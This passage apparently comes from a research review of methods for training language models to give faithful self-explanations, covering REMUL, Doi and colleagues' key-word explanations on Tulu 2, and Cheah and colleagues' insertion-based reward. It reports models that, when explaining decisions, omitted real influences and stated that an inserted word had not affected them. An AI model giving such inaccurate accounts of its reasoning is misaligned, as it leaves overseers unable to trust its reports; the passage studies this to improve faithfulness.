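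Training with REMUL on FOLIO's own training questions, instead of the usual training set, raised accuracy on FOLIO from 77.3% to 83.0%. But hint mentions fell to 61.3%, below the untrained model's 63.0%.

### Training the explanation after the answer

REMUL changes the reasoning that comes before an answer. Two other studies train models to describe their decisions afterwards.

#### Learning to name the word that mattered

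In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built approximately faithful explanations from a model's own behaviour and trained the model on them. The models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2. After the model classified a text, they replaced each word in turn with a redaction marker and computed that word's comprehensiveness score. They used the highest-scoring word as the target explanation. For the text "I hate waking up early", which the model classified as negative, the target was "hate".

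Training used 50,000 of these targets, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to keep the models from forgetting other skills. Other versions learned to return the text with the key word blanked out or replaced by one that should reverse the answer, such as "love" for "hate". An explanation counts as faithful if the edit changes the model's answer.

Training raised this score in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and type of explanation. The table shows the results for naming a word, together with the models' accuracy at classifying the texts, in per cent.

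| Model | Measure | Tweet sentiment | SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Faithful explanations | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
| 7 billion | Accuracy | 73.7 → 80.4 | 76.0 → 68.5 | 75.0 → 53.2 |
| 13 billion | Faithful explanations | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| 13 billion | Accuracy | 71.2 → 78.8 | 81.4 → 65.3 | 81.5 → 59.7 |

The faithfulness scores can only go so high because often no single word decides a model's answer. In a sample of the tweets used for training, removing the most influential word changed the answer only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one. When removing that word doesn't change the answer, a model that correctly names it still counts as unfaithful. Given this limit, the trained models did well on tweets, even though their scores look low.

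Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but their results include large drops for this type of explanation, of about 22 points on news topics with both models and 16 points on SNLI with the larger one. The classifications changed a great deal even though the training loss covered only the words of the explanation. Blanking out the key word lowered accuracy on news topics by less than one point. Lower accuracy may also inflate the faithfulness score, since a model that has become less confident in its answers will change them more easily when a word is removed. This can't fully account for the faithfulness scores, because accuracy and faithfulness both rose on tweets and both fell for the smaller model on news.

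Some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training data. After the larger model learned to name the key word in tweets, its explanations became 7.2 points more faithful on SNLI and 4.4 points more faithful on news. The other two types of explanation, blanking out words and replacing them, showed little transfer to new tasks. Training a model to name the key word in tweets also made it better at the other two types on tweets, which it hadn't practised. This suggests it learned something about which words matter, beyond the format of the answer.

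#### Rewarding a model for admitting an influence

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) turned the insertion test into a reward. In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late", the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take credit, and its explanation should then mention "secretly". If the inserted word doesn't change the answer, the explanation should leave it out.

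The reward is 1 if the explanation meets this condition and 0 otherwise. Half of the training examples contained an insertion that changed the answer and half contained one that didn't, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn only 0.5 on average. This is an advantage over the plain reward for mentioning hints in the REMUL experiments. That reward raised hint mentions by 12.6 points but lowered accuracy and both AOC scores.

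Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then measured the correlation on new examples between an insertion's influence on the model and the model's mention of it. For inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If a model mentions about half of the insertions, these correlations mean that it chooses correctly whether to mention an insertion about 77% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For inserted opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper reports correlations of 0.664 and 0.607, but it reports the same two figures for a different experiment, so one pair may be a mistake.

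In that other experiment, the models learned by supervised training to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. They became fairly good at detecting the influence when asked, but this evidently didn't lead them to disclose it. When they had to explain a decision in their own words, they still failed to mention the influence, and often wrote that the word hadn't affected them.

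The trained behaviour transferred to new datasets much better than to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama reached a correlation of only 0.178 on inserted opinions. Qwen showed no transfer, and training on opinions didn't help either model with inserted words. This is a serious limitation because users want to know about influences that nobody thought to include in the training.

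The researchers determined which insertions were influential only once, from the model's behaviour before training. As training changes the model, an insertion that used to alter its answer may stop doing so, but the model would still earn the reward for mentioning it. Some of the trained model's explanations may therefore describe how it behaved before training.

The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, particularly when they judged that the insertion had no influence. A short explanation is less likely to mention something it shouldn't, but it gives the reader less information. Cheah and colleagues didn't measure how the training affected the accuracy of the answers. Accuracy could have fallen even though the updates applied only to the text of the explanations. Doi and colleagues restricted their updates in the same way, and Tulu 2 misclassified over 40% of news articles after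 that training.
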